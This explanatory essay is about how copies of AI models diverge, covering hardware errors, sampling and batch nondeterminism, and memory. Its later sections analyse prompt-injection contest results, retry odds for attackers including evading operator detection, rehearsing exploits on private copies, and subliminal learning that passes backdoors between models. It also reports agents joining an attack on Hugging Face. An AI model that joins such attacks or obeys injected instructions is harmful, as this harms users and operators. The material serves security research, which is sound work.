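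Google engineers reported the same problem that year in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), which calls such units mercurial cores. They found a few in every several thousand machines, according to a passage quoted in SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*. One core encrypted data incorrectly but reversed its own error when decrypting, so the data came back intact on that core but came out as gibberish on any other machine.

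Checking a copy requires a reference from outside the machine being tested, such as a hash of the master that a healthy machine computed earlier. If a defective core corrupts the copy or miscalculates its hash, the result will almost certainly differ from that reference. The worst likely outcome is that someone replaces a good copy.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine from four generations, with no clear improvement. Testing before deployment caught only 12 per cent of the defective machines of one widely used type. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bits flipped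 by causes such as cosmic rays.

Defective chips still get most of their calculations right. Mitra and colleagues found that known defective AI chips produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. A fleet of a million such chips would contain about 1,000 defective ones and, if all were typical, would produce roughly one wrong output an hour. These errors come from the chip rather than the template, so moving an instance to a healthy machine ends them, whereas a mutated ramet keeps its mutation wherever it grows.

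Wrong values are seldom obvious. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects throughout the circuitry of a data-centre graphics processor. Only 1 per cent of the corrupted values were infinities or the special code for "not a number", which software can easily spot. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers, most of which had more than one wrong bit.

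Software also introduces silent errors. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 of them from the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. A software bug can affect every instance running on the same version of the program, so it doesn't necessarily make them differ.

### What a flipped bit does to a model's answers

The effect of a flipped bit depends largely on its position in the number. A common 16-bit format stores each parameter in a kind of scientific notation, with ten bits for the fraction and five for the exponent. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the value by less than 0.1 per cent, while flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small number by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that errors in the lowest bits were almost harmless and that the highest bits were the most sensitive.

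Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one randomly chosen bit at a time in three language models with between 3.8 and 8.5 billion parameters and measured the models' accuracy on 13 sets of questions. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell most on a programming test, from 42.4 to 37.4 per cent, and by less than one percentage point on several other tests. Most flips change little, but a few ruin an answer, a difference the averages don't show.

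A model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can spread. Huang and colleagues found that, in the longer tasks, a flipped bit in a stored parameter did more damage than a momentary error in a calculation, because the model uses the parameter at every step. One model sometimes switched from English to Chinese. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists incoherent text, gradual drift in meaning and abrupt failure among the possible results.

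A large number of random errors can also have little effect. The experiments in *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped bits in a small model with 8-bit parameters at a rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 billion times the illustrative copying rate above. In most of the 500 trials, the model still predicted text about as well as usual, but in 26 its performance collapsed.

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, not resistance to exploits. But if most flipped bits leave a model's answers unchanged, most damaged copies will presumably be vulnerable to the same exploits as intact ones. A flip that blocked an exploit would have to change the relevant behaviour without damaging the rest, and no process selects for such flips the way the Taiwanese trials selected for resistant bananas.

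### Errors made while a template is in training

Training a model differs from copying one in that each step adjusts the parameters left by the previous step, so an error can carry forward. There is no master copy to check against because the finished model does not exist yet, so the only way to be sure that a step is right is to compute it again.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared 15 healthy machines with 15 that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption. When they fixed the order of every operation, all the healthy machines produced exactly the same results. When they trained models on the defective machines, the parameters drifted from the correct values, but the training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked nearly identical. One defective machine matched its healthy counterpart for 450 steps before its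 model began to diverge.

Most of the resulting models were no worse. The team also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, by training it further for particular tasks. Nearly all the versions trained on defective machines did about as well as the one trained on a healthy machine. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training for a reading-comprehension test, and that model got every question wrong. Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

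Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the errors with the most lasting effects can be the hardest to notice. They disturbed different parts of two small models during training. Faults in the calculations that decide how much weight each word gives to the others caused only a modest jump in the loss, but the largest difference by the end. Faults elsewhere in the forward calculation caused bigger jumps that faded. To catch errors, they do the sensitive calculations twice and compare 128-bit fingerprints of the results. Part of the fingerprint includes each number's position, so errors in different places are less likely to cancel out than in a simple checksum. The system lengthened training by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead watch for suspicious updates and redo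 the latest step when they find one.

An error in the finished master does not make copies differ from one another. The developer computes the master's hash after training, so every copy that passes the hash check has the same error.

### Versions that are not copies

People often describe several related files as the same model when they are different templates. Compression is one source of this confusion. Some methods, such as the one used in ZIP files, shrink a file and later restore every bit. Developers usually shrink AI models by rounding each parameter to fewer bits instead. Rounding a 16-bit number to one of the 256 values that 8 bits can represent permanently discards detail. The result is a new template with its own hash, which developers can copy as exactly as the first.

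Fine-tuning also changes the parameters and makes a new template. A distilled model has even less in common with the original file, because its developer trains a separate, usually smaller, network to imitate the original model's outputs. The hash of any of these files will differ from the original's, but it doesn't show how much the file changed, because changing one bit and retraining the whole model both produce an unrelated string.

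Ma and colleagues found that the original Mistral 7B and its fine-tuned version gave different answers to 45 per cent of the reading-comprehension questions and 82 per cent of a set of mathematics questions. When the researchers fine-tuned the model twice on healthy machines, changing only the random order of the training examples, the two versions still gave different answers to 7 per cent of the reading questions and 57 per cent of the mathematics questions. The mathematics questions were hard for both versions, which answered fewer than 40 per cent correctly and often gave different wrong answers.

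## How running copies of one template come to differ

Two copies of a template that pass the hash check are identical files, but two people can ask two instances of a chatbot the same question and get different answers. The difference must come from how the machines run the file or from what each instance receives.

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. In an essay on duplicate brains, Bostrom imagines two identical computers, each running a program that simulates a mind and the virtual world around it. If the computers make no mistakes and the programs start from the same state, they "evolve in exact lockstep". Both minds see the same things and think the same thoughts for as long as the programs run. Bostrom argues that they have two experiences between them rather than one.

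The online essay *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* considers minds that cannot influence each other and stay alike only because they run the same program on the same inputs. In a comment, one reader notes that whatever one of them deliberately did, all of them would do at the same moment. Ramets could not match each other like this even in identical soil, because their cells make proteins in random bursts.

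Instances of an AI model could run in lockstep too, but operators seldom run them that way.

### Random choice of words

An AI model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z(i) ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(z(j) ÷ T) over all tokens j)

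Here z(i) is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks that token.

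At any other temperature, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two instances with the same input can choose differently. In the example, at a temperature of 1, they would choose the same token 51 per cent of the time. They would agree on ten such choices in a row about once in 800 attempts. Most choices in real text are more predictable, but an answer may contain hundreds of them.

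When a model controls an agent, differences in the wording it generates can lead to different actions. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent that handles refunds. Given the same message, it might ask the customer a question in one run, look up the account in another and refer the case to a person in a third.

Operators can remove these differences because the draws are not truly random. Software usually generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal point out that each step is deterministic if the seed, model, input, method of choosing tokens and arithmetic are all fixed. Two instances with the same seed would then write the same answer, and an operator who recorded the seed could reproduce it later.

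Developmental noise is the closest biological counterpart to random sampling, but its effects often last for life, as with the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. An instance samples anew at each token, with the same probabilities as any other instance that has received the same input. If a tester starts a new conversation for each trial, an instance that gave a strange answer last time is no more likely than the others to give one next time, so repeatability is zero.

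A chance difference between instances can last throughout a conversation. If an instance happens to agree to a request early on, that agreement stays in its context and can influence its later replies. This is a little like the way a brief fluctuation in an embryo can determine where a nerve cell connects, except that the effect on the instance ends with the conversation.

### Arithmetic that depends on other users

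Instances often give different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature is set to zero, which ought to make their answers identical. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps only a limited number of digits, and round the result of each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4, depending on the order of addition. If it adds the numbers from left to right, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 each time and finishes with 1000. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds 1008 to 1010. The exact total is 1012.

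AI models run mostly on graphics processors, chips that divide work among many cores. The calculations that produce a language model's answers do not depend on which core finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, therefore rejects a common theory that copies give different answers because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results in that order. A graphics processor that repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times got the same result every time.

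According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is the number of people using the server. To save time, a server processes requests together in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how many requests are waiting. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone in its batch, the software may split the sum between two cores to keep them busy, so the chip computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each core can take a whole sum and add the numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Other users' requests therefore change the order of addition and so the rounding, although no information passes between requests.

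At a temperature of zero, a rounding difference changes the answer only where two tokens have almost equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. At the 103rd, the answers split over Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City". By the end there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore match less than 8 per cent of the time.

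That figure comes from one prompt and one model, but the same cause has a wider effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the graphics processors, can significantly change a model's responses. Models that write out long chains of reasoning are especially sensitive, because a small difference near the start can lead to different reasoning and sometimes a different final answer.

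Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that each request's numbers are always added in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The change also slowed the software. A smaller model took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, up from 26.

### Making instances match

SGLang's developers adopted the remedy the same month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that it adds about 34 per cent to SGLang's running time. According to *LLM-42* (January 2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer could force its whole batch through the slower calculations and cut the server's output by 56 per cent. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why people used the method mostly for debugging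 and verification. It proposes producing answers at full speed, checking them periodically with a slower fixed calculation, and redoing any part that fails the check.

AI developers also have a reason to want exact agreement during training. In reinforcement learning, instances of a model produce answers, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. If rounding makes the training program calculate slightly different probabilities from those the instances used, it bases its adjustments on the wrong probabilities. In a test on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines Lab found that this mismatch eventually made the model's performance collapse. Making the calculations identical prevented the collapse, as did a statistical correction. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has since built reproducible calculations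 into the training of its V4 model.

Zhao and colleagues found a faster way to get matching answers. A request's position in a batch usually has no effect on the rounding if the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore reads each user's prompt on its own, then writes all the answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. It produced between 15 and 324 per cent more text per second than the method that fixes the order of every sum. It suits a busy server, since dummy requests waste most of the computing power when there are few real ones. Tests on 32 prompts for each of three models gave identical results, but the answers were at most eight tokens long, whereas the first difference in the Feynman test appeared only after 102 tokens.

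By September 2026 both vLLM and SGLang offered reproducible modes. Qin and colleagues tested these modes by running the same prompts alone and in batches of various sizes, then comparing the scores of every possible next token bit by bit. The table gives the number of matches out of 296 comparisons for two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 4B.

| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
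|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, reproducible | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, reproducible | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

In this test, the reproducible modes matched in every comparison for Llama but failed in about a third for Gemma. Other changes caused further mismatches. When the software divided Gemma's prompts into chunks of a different size, none of the 90 comparisons matched in vLLM's reproducible mode. A mismatch means only that some score differed in at least one bit, so the model might still have chosen the same token.

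Vosti, the team's own program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The team also gives a mathematical proof that it should always match if the chip and certain supporting software work as expected. Under those conditions, two instances with the same seed and input would produce the same output. Vosti wrote answers faster than vLLM's reproducible modes but more slowly than the default modes of either program.

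None of these methods makes different kinds of machine give the same answers. Zhao and colleagues promise matching answers only on the same type of chip with the same software. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) discusses pairs of programs that each give the same result every time, but whose results differ from each other. Such a difference can last as long as an instance stays on one type of machine.

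Rounding, like random sampling, most resembles developmental noise because it introduces small, unplanned differences that can grow. However, the noise in a living cell comes largely from the cell's own molecules, while rounding differences depend on who else is using the server. Engineers can eliminate these differences if they accept slower answers, but breeders cannot stop molecules from colliding at random.

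### What each instance reads

Most of the obvious differences between instances come from their inputs. A model's context is everything it receives before it writes the next token. It may include the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the results of tools the model has used.

Differences can arise even when two users type the same words. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent whose context includes the refund policy and the customer's history, and which can search a database of orders. If the database changes between two runs, so does the context. A web page may also change, a tool may take too long to respond, or the clock may show a different time. Fixing the seed does not prevent these differences, so to repeat a run, an operator has to save the context and every tool result and supply them again.

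*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that tests AI models, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in contact with one another joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents ran several models, so they were not all copies of one template, but Greenblatt (2026), in the same report, says that one internal model was the main one involved and attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

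The environment is the biological counterpart of an instance's context. Leaves on different branches of the Oregon cottonwood used their genes differently, probably in large part because the branches grew in different conditions. But the environment also causes lasting changes in a tree's body. A drought leaves a narrow growth ring, and a shaded stem grows tall and thin. By contrast, when an operator clears an instance's context, the parameters are exactly as they were before the conversation began.

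Natural environments vary whether or not anyone wants them to. Even in a level field, one plant gets more water than its neighbour. An operator, by contrast, can give a million instances of a model the same instructions and tools, and operators often do, because it is easier than writing different ones. Users then provide most of the variety through their conversations.

### Memory and further training

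Some chatbots and agents save notes from one conversation and add them to the context of later ones, which can create lasting differences between instances. After a year, two assistants that began with the same template and instructions may each hold hundreds of notes about a different employer, and may consistently differ in how they respond to the same request.

Epigenetic marks are the nearest counterpart to saved notes. Both change behaviour without changing the sequence or template, and both can last through many rounds of copying. But most lasting changes in the cottonwood's methylation seem to have been random copying errors, while notes record what happened to the instance. An operator can copy the notes exactly, give them to a thousand other instances or delete them all, whereas a ramet passes its marks only to the cells and plants that grow from it and loses a few of them every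 year.

Notes affect a model only when the software puts them into its context. If the software retrieves the wrong notes, or none, the instance behaves as though the relevant ones did not exist. An assistant might therefore be wary of a request on Monday and accept it on Tuesday because a search missed the note about it.

Further training makes a deeper difference, because it changes the parameters themselves. It usually happens separately from ordinary use, so a chatbot's parameters stay fixed while people talk to it, and an instance acquires nothing like a mutation however long the conversation lasts. If a developer fine-tunes a copy, every instance run from the new template has the changes.

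A mutation that has reached every cell of a ramet resembles a fine-tuned change to a template, in that all the ramet's descendants inherit it. But mutations are rare and arise whether or not they are useful, while fine-tuning can slightly alter nearly every parameter in a direction determined by the training data. A mutation also has to spread through a growing tip, whereas the developer can replace the old template on every machine in a day, which would leave the population as uniform as before.

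### How copies of an emulated brain might diverge

An AI model can keep its memories in a text file separate from its parameters. A brain stores memories largely by strengthening and weakening its synapses, so a brain emulation that could learn would constantly change its equivalent of parameters. Copies of the emulation would start with the same synapses, including those that chance had placed during the original brain's development, but they would soon stop being bitwise identical unless they had identical experiences.

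In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) forecasts what a society of such copies would be like. He assumes that brain emulations, or ems, become cheap, and works out the consequences using standard economics and social science. A new em would have exactly the same memories and mental habits as the em it was copied from, "but with new diverging experiences from that point forward". The forecast depends on ems becoming cheap and on other assumptions, such as competitive markets with little regulation, and there are no ems to test it on.

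In Hanson's scenario, most copies would have little time to diverge. Ems would do most of their work through short-lived copies called spurs, which they would make at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close. Many spurs would work for only one subjective hour. Hanson expects a typical em to have a subjective age of 50 or more, which is about 440,000 hours. After an hour of work each, two spurs of such an em would share all but about one part in 440,000 of their past.

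Employers would also have reasons to keep workers alike. Hanson thinks they would want trainees to vary widely, so that some turned out exceptionally well, but would want workers to perform consistently. They could therefore train one em and copy it many times, much as Taiwan's breeders multiplied their resistant bananas.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers how a group of copies might prevent their values from diverging as their experiences differ. The group could delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman suggests that a government could staff an entire police force or army with copies whose values never drifted. If a copy learned something useful, the group could save a new state that included it and make later copies from that. The plan requires emulations that accept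 their own deletion, and he argues that competition would favour them.

Copies that lived longer would drift further apart. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly, and minds to become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. After a few subjective centuries, these minds could no longer compete with younger ems and would have to retire. He leaves open whether copies would lose their sense of being the same person gradually or in sudden steps as they grew apart.

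## How an exploit found on one copy carries over to the others

Someone who wants to exploit many instances of a template can start with one, and can do so in private if they have the template file.

### Rehearsing on a private copy

The holder of a template can start an instance and try a trick on it. If the trick fails, they can delete the instance and start another from the same file, and the new one will have no memory of the attempt. Nobody else sees the failures, and only the cost of computing limits the number of attempts.

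In a hypothetical case, an employer wants to hire 1,000 copies of a digital bookkeeper. Her work is worth £30 an hour to the employer, and she would accept any wage from £14 upwards but doesn't reveal this. The employer obtains her template, starts a private copy and offers it £20 an hour, which it accepts. After a reset it accepts £15, and after another it refuses £12.50. By halving the remaining range each time, the employer needs at most eight offers to find the lowest wage between £10 and £30 that she would accept, to the nearest 10p. The employer then offers £14 to all 1,000 copies, and they all accept. At £20, they would together have earned £6,000 an hour more.

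The same test would be much less useful on human clones. A clone who turned down £12.50 would remember it and might warn the others. The lowest wage each clone would accept would also vary slightly, and if these wages were spread evenly on either side of £14, about half the clones would refuse £14. The short-lived copies that Hanson imagines would suit the employer far better, because they would all start work from the same saved state.

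*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies this kind of rehearsal in games where one player can pay to simulate another and learn what it will do before the real game begins. The paper compares this to paying for the other player to commit itself in advance, so the simulated player can sometimes gain. If the bookkeeper refused every offer below £20, the employer's search would end at £20, and the employer would pay that because her work is worth £30. In an ordinary negotiation, the employer might have thought she was bluffing. But she cannot tell a rehearsal from a real offer, so she would also have to turn down an employer who could afford only £14.

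Simulation can also build trust. A lender who had watched a private copy repay a loan many times would have good reason to lend to the other copies.

Randomness makes rehearsal less precise. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes simulations that reveal a player's exact move from those that reveal only the odds of each move. Against a robot that chooses evenly at random, someone who can predict the exact move wins every time. Someone with the template could do this only if they also knew the seed the software will use. The employer, though, needs only the odds, because if the bookkeeper's copies accept £14 nine times in ten, about 900 of the 1,000 will take it.

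A parasite cannot practice infecting an exact copy of its next host. Cavendish banana plants are nearly identical, and the fungus TR4 can adapt to them over many generations because the strains that infect them best leave the most spores. But it adapts by infecting real plants, in fields where growers can see them wilt. An animal that survives an infection is often harder to infect again because it keeps memory cells, and the parasite cannot return it to its earlier state.

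How much people can rehearse an exploit on an AI model depends on who has the model file. Some companies publish the file, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model in private. Others offer the model only through a service, where each new conversation usually begins from the same state but the company can record every attempt.

Even a limited rehearsal can help attackers choose which attacks to use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. They used prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in an email, web page or other material that the agent reads. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted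 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The successes were about 3 per cent of all attempts and 13 per cent of those submitted.

### When the other copies are doing something else

Two instances with the same parameters and input calculate the same scores, apart from rounding, so any particular response is equally likely from either. To simplify their calculations, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fix the method of choosing tokens, which makes each model a deterministic function. On that assumption, any input that compromises one copy compromises them all.

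Outside such calculations, instances rarely have exactly the same input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that one hidden instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker targeting anyone in particular. But each agent reads the page during its own task, with its own instructions and conversation.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which most successful attacks were specific to one task and one model, but some were much more general. One injection template, tried across many tasks, made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58 per cent of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 45 per cent, and Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B each in 33 per cent. Even this attack failed in at least two-fifths of the tasks on every model.

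In the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. They warn that participants could see a strategy succeed against one model and adapt it for another, which may exaggerate how well strategies carry over. They also gave participants information that a real attacker would have to discover, such as the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action to aim for.

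An exploit may work on a model in one setting and fail in all the others. Anthropic had an automated attacker make 200 attempts on Claude Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was roughly 7.5 per cent.

VentureBeat reports an even sharper contrast for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts worked. When the model used a graphical interface, the first attempt had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success by the 200th was 78.6 per cent. The setting may not explain the whole difference, because the attacker may have used different scenarios in each one, as in Anthropic's later tests.

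The scenarios in these tests differed in task, tools and earlier conversation, but the results do not show how much long-term memory protects an instance. An assistant whose notes describe a past fraud against its user might recognise a similar one that fools a copy without those notes.

Instances can also differ in the software that surrounds them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, a different Claude model answers it. A dangerous request that works on Mythos may therefore never reach the same parameters through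 Fable.

In all these cases, the situation protects the copy. A resistant banana plant keeps its resistance when a grower moves it to another field, but an instance that resisted an attack in one scenario would be as vulnerable as any other in a scenario where the attack works.

### Trying again after a failure

If an instance chooses its words partly at random, an exploit that fails once may work the next time. Suppose that it has probability p of working at each attempt and that the attempts are independent. It fails each time with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one works is:

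1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the chance that all k = 100 attempts fail is (1 − p)^k = 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the attacker has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This chance passes one half at the 35th attempt. The odds are the same for a hundred attempts on one instance as for one attempt on each of a hundred, as long as every attempt begins afresh.

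A resistant plant stays resistant however many spores arrive, but an instance that resisted an exploit last time may only have been lucky.

The formula assumes that p is the same in every situation, but tests suggest it varies. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat and the rest from Anthropic. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a single benchmark.

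| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

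The measured figure is lower in every row, and much lower in three, probably because some situations are far more vulnerable than others. If an exploit works 4 per cent of the time in half of all situations and never in the rest, the average is still 2 per cent. But after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 49 per cent of situations, compared with the 87 per cent the formula gives.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 in a web browser show the same unevenness. The attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and about 48 attempts (3.7 per cent) succeeded. The successes came from only 11 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts worked. If all 129 had been equally vulnerable, about 40 would have had at least one success. If the 11 scenarios were equally vulnerable and the others immune, the repeatability, as defined for the Amazon mollies, would be about 0.4. Here, though,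 it measures lasting differences between scenarios, since the model was the same throughout.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that when success rates are averaged over many different prompts, the negative logarithm of the average falls as a power of the number of attempts. With an exponent of 0.4, chosen to fit the Opus 4.5 figures, the success rate after k attempts is e^(−3.06 ÷ k^0.4). That gives 30 per cent after ten attempts and 62 per cent after 100, close to the measured 33.6 and 63. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, but the attacker's chances keep improving.

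Repeated attempts on the operator's instances also give the operator more chances to notice, which an attacker can avoid by rehearsing on a private copy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the operator, who then blocks the exploit on every instance. With p = 0.02, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding and a 4.9 per cent chance of alerting the operator. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens therefore succeeds with probability 2 ÷ (2 + 4.9), or about 29 per cent.

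In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could defeat many randomised defences for image classifiers by averaging over the random choices. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and others, *The attacker moves second*, as evidence that adaptive attacks can also easily get past defences for language models that had reported an attack success rate of zero. In the 2026 contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

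### A weakness that depends on a common origin

Most exploits work on a system whether or not it has copies, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, usually depends on two models being very similar.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher (the model before any fine-tuning) and never sees the instruction about owls. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal and mentions owls in answers to everyday questions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found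 the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that had started training from different random parameters. Their mathematical explanation was that training a student on its teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction if both began from the same point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models called Pythia to test how much of that common origin is necessary. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher that had no preference.

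When the teacher and student came from the same base model, 97 per cent of students were more likely to name the animal than every control. Among those students, the median gain in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the two models had the same starting parameters but were trained on their text in a different order, 47 per cent of students were more likely to name the animal than every control, with a median gain of 6 points. When both the starting parameters and the order differed, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

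The pattern was weaker in a second family of models, OLMo, where the share fell from 86 per cent for the same model to 37 per cent when both the starting parameters and the training text differed. Some transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models. A common origin therefore makes subliminal learning much stronger but is not necessary for it.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

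*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction given to the teacher model shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student model learns to shift its own activity the same way. Part of that direction is specific to each model, which would explain why transfer is weaker between different models. In the paper's experiments, adding such a shift directly did not produce preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

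Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. A lower rank means fewer additional parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. Feng and colleagues did find that LoRA matters a great deal. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student whose parameters were all free to change named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while a student with the lowest possible rank did so 87 per cent of the time. But other ways of restraining a student's changes also strengthened the effect, and so did adding more lists. Tang and colleagues produced it without LoRA in a small Pythia model. LoRA therefore seems to amplify subliminal learning but is not its only cause.

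*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned abilities and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, can pass between models this way, just as a taste for owls can. In one experiment, researchers taught a model to count letters and had it answer ordinary instructions. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on those answers, and the copy became better at counting letters. A control copy, trained on answers from a model that had not been taught to count letters, stayed at 26.6 per cent accuracy.

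Someone with a copy of a base model could therefore, in principle, produce harmless-looking data that changed other copies. The data would affect the instances people talk to only if a developer fine-tuned the template for those instances on it.

### What a defender gains from identical copies

A developer can benefit from identical copies too, because a test of one copy applies to all the others in the same situation. By contrast, each result that Taiwan's banana breeders obtained held only for one plantlet and its offspring. When Anthropic had an attacker make 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 in coding tasks, 0.56 per cent succeeded. The same attacks should succeed at about the same rate against any instance of Opus 5 in those tasks.

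Testing each question once is not enough, because attackers can retry an exploit that fails the first time. A single attempt will miss an exploit with a 2 per cent success rate 98 times in 100. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore tested each of 50 forbidden requests 100 times on a Llama model, with an ordinary amount of randomness in its answers, instead of relying only on a setting that gives the same answer every time.

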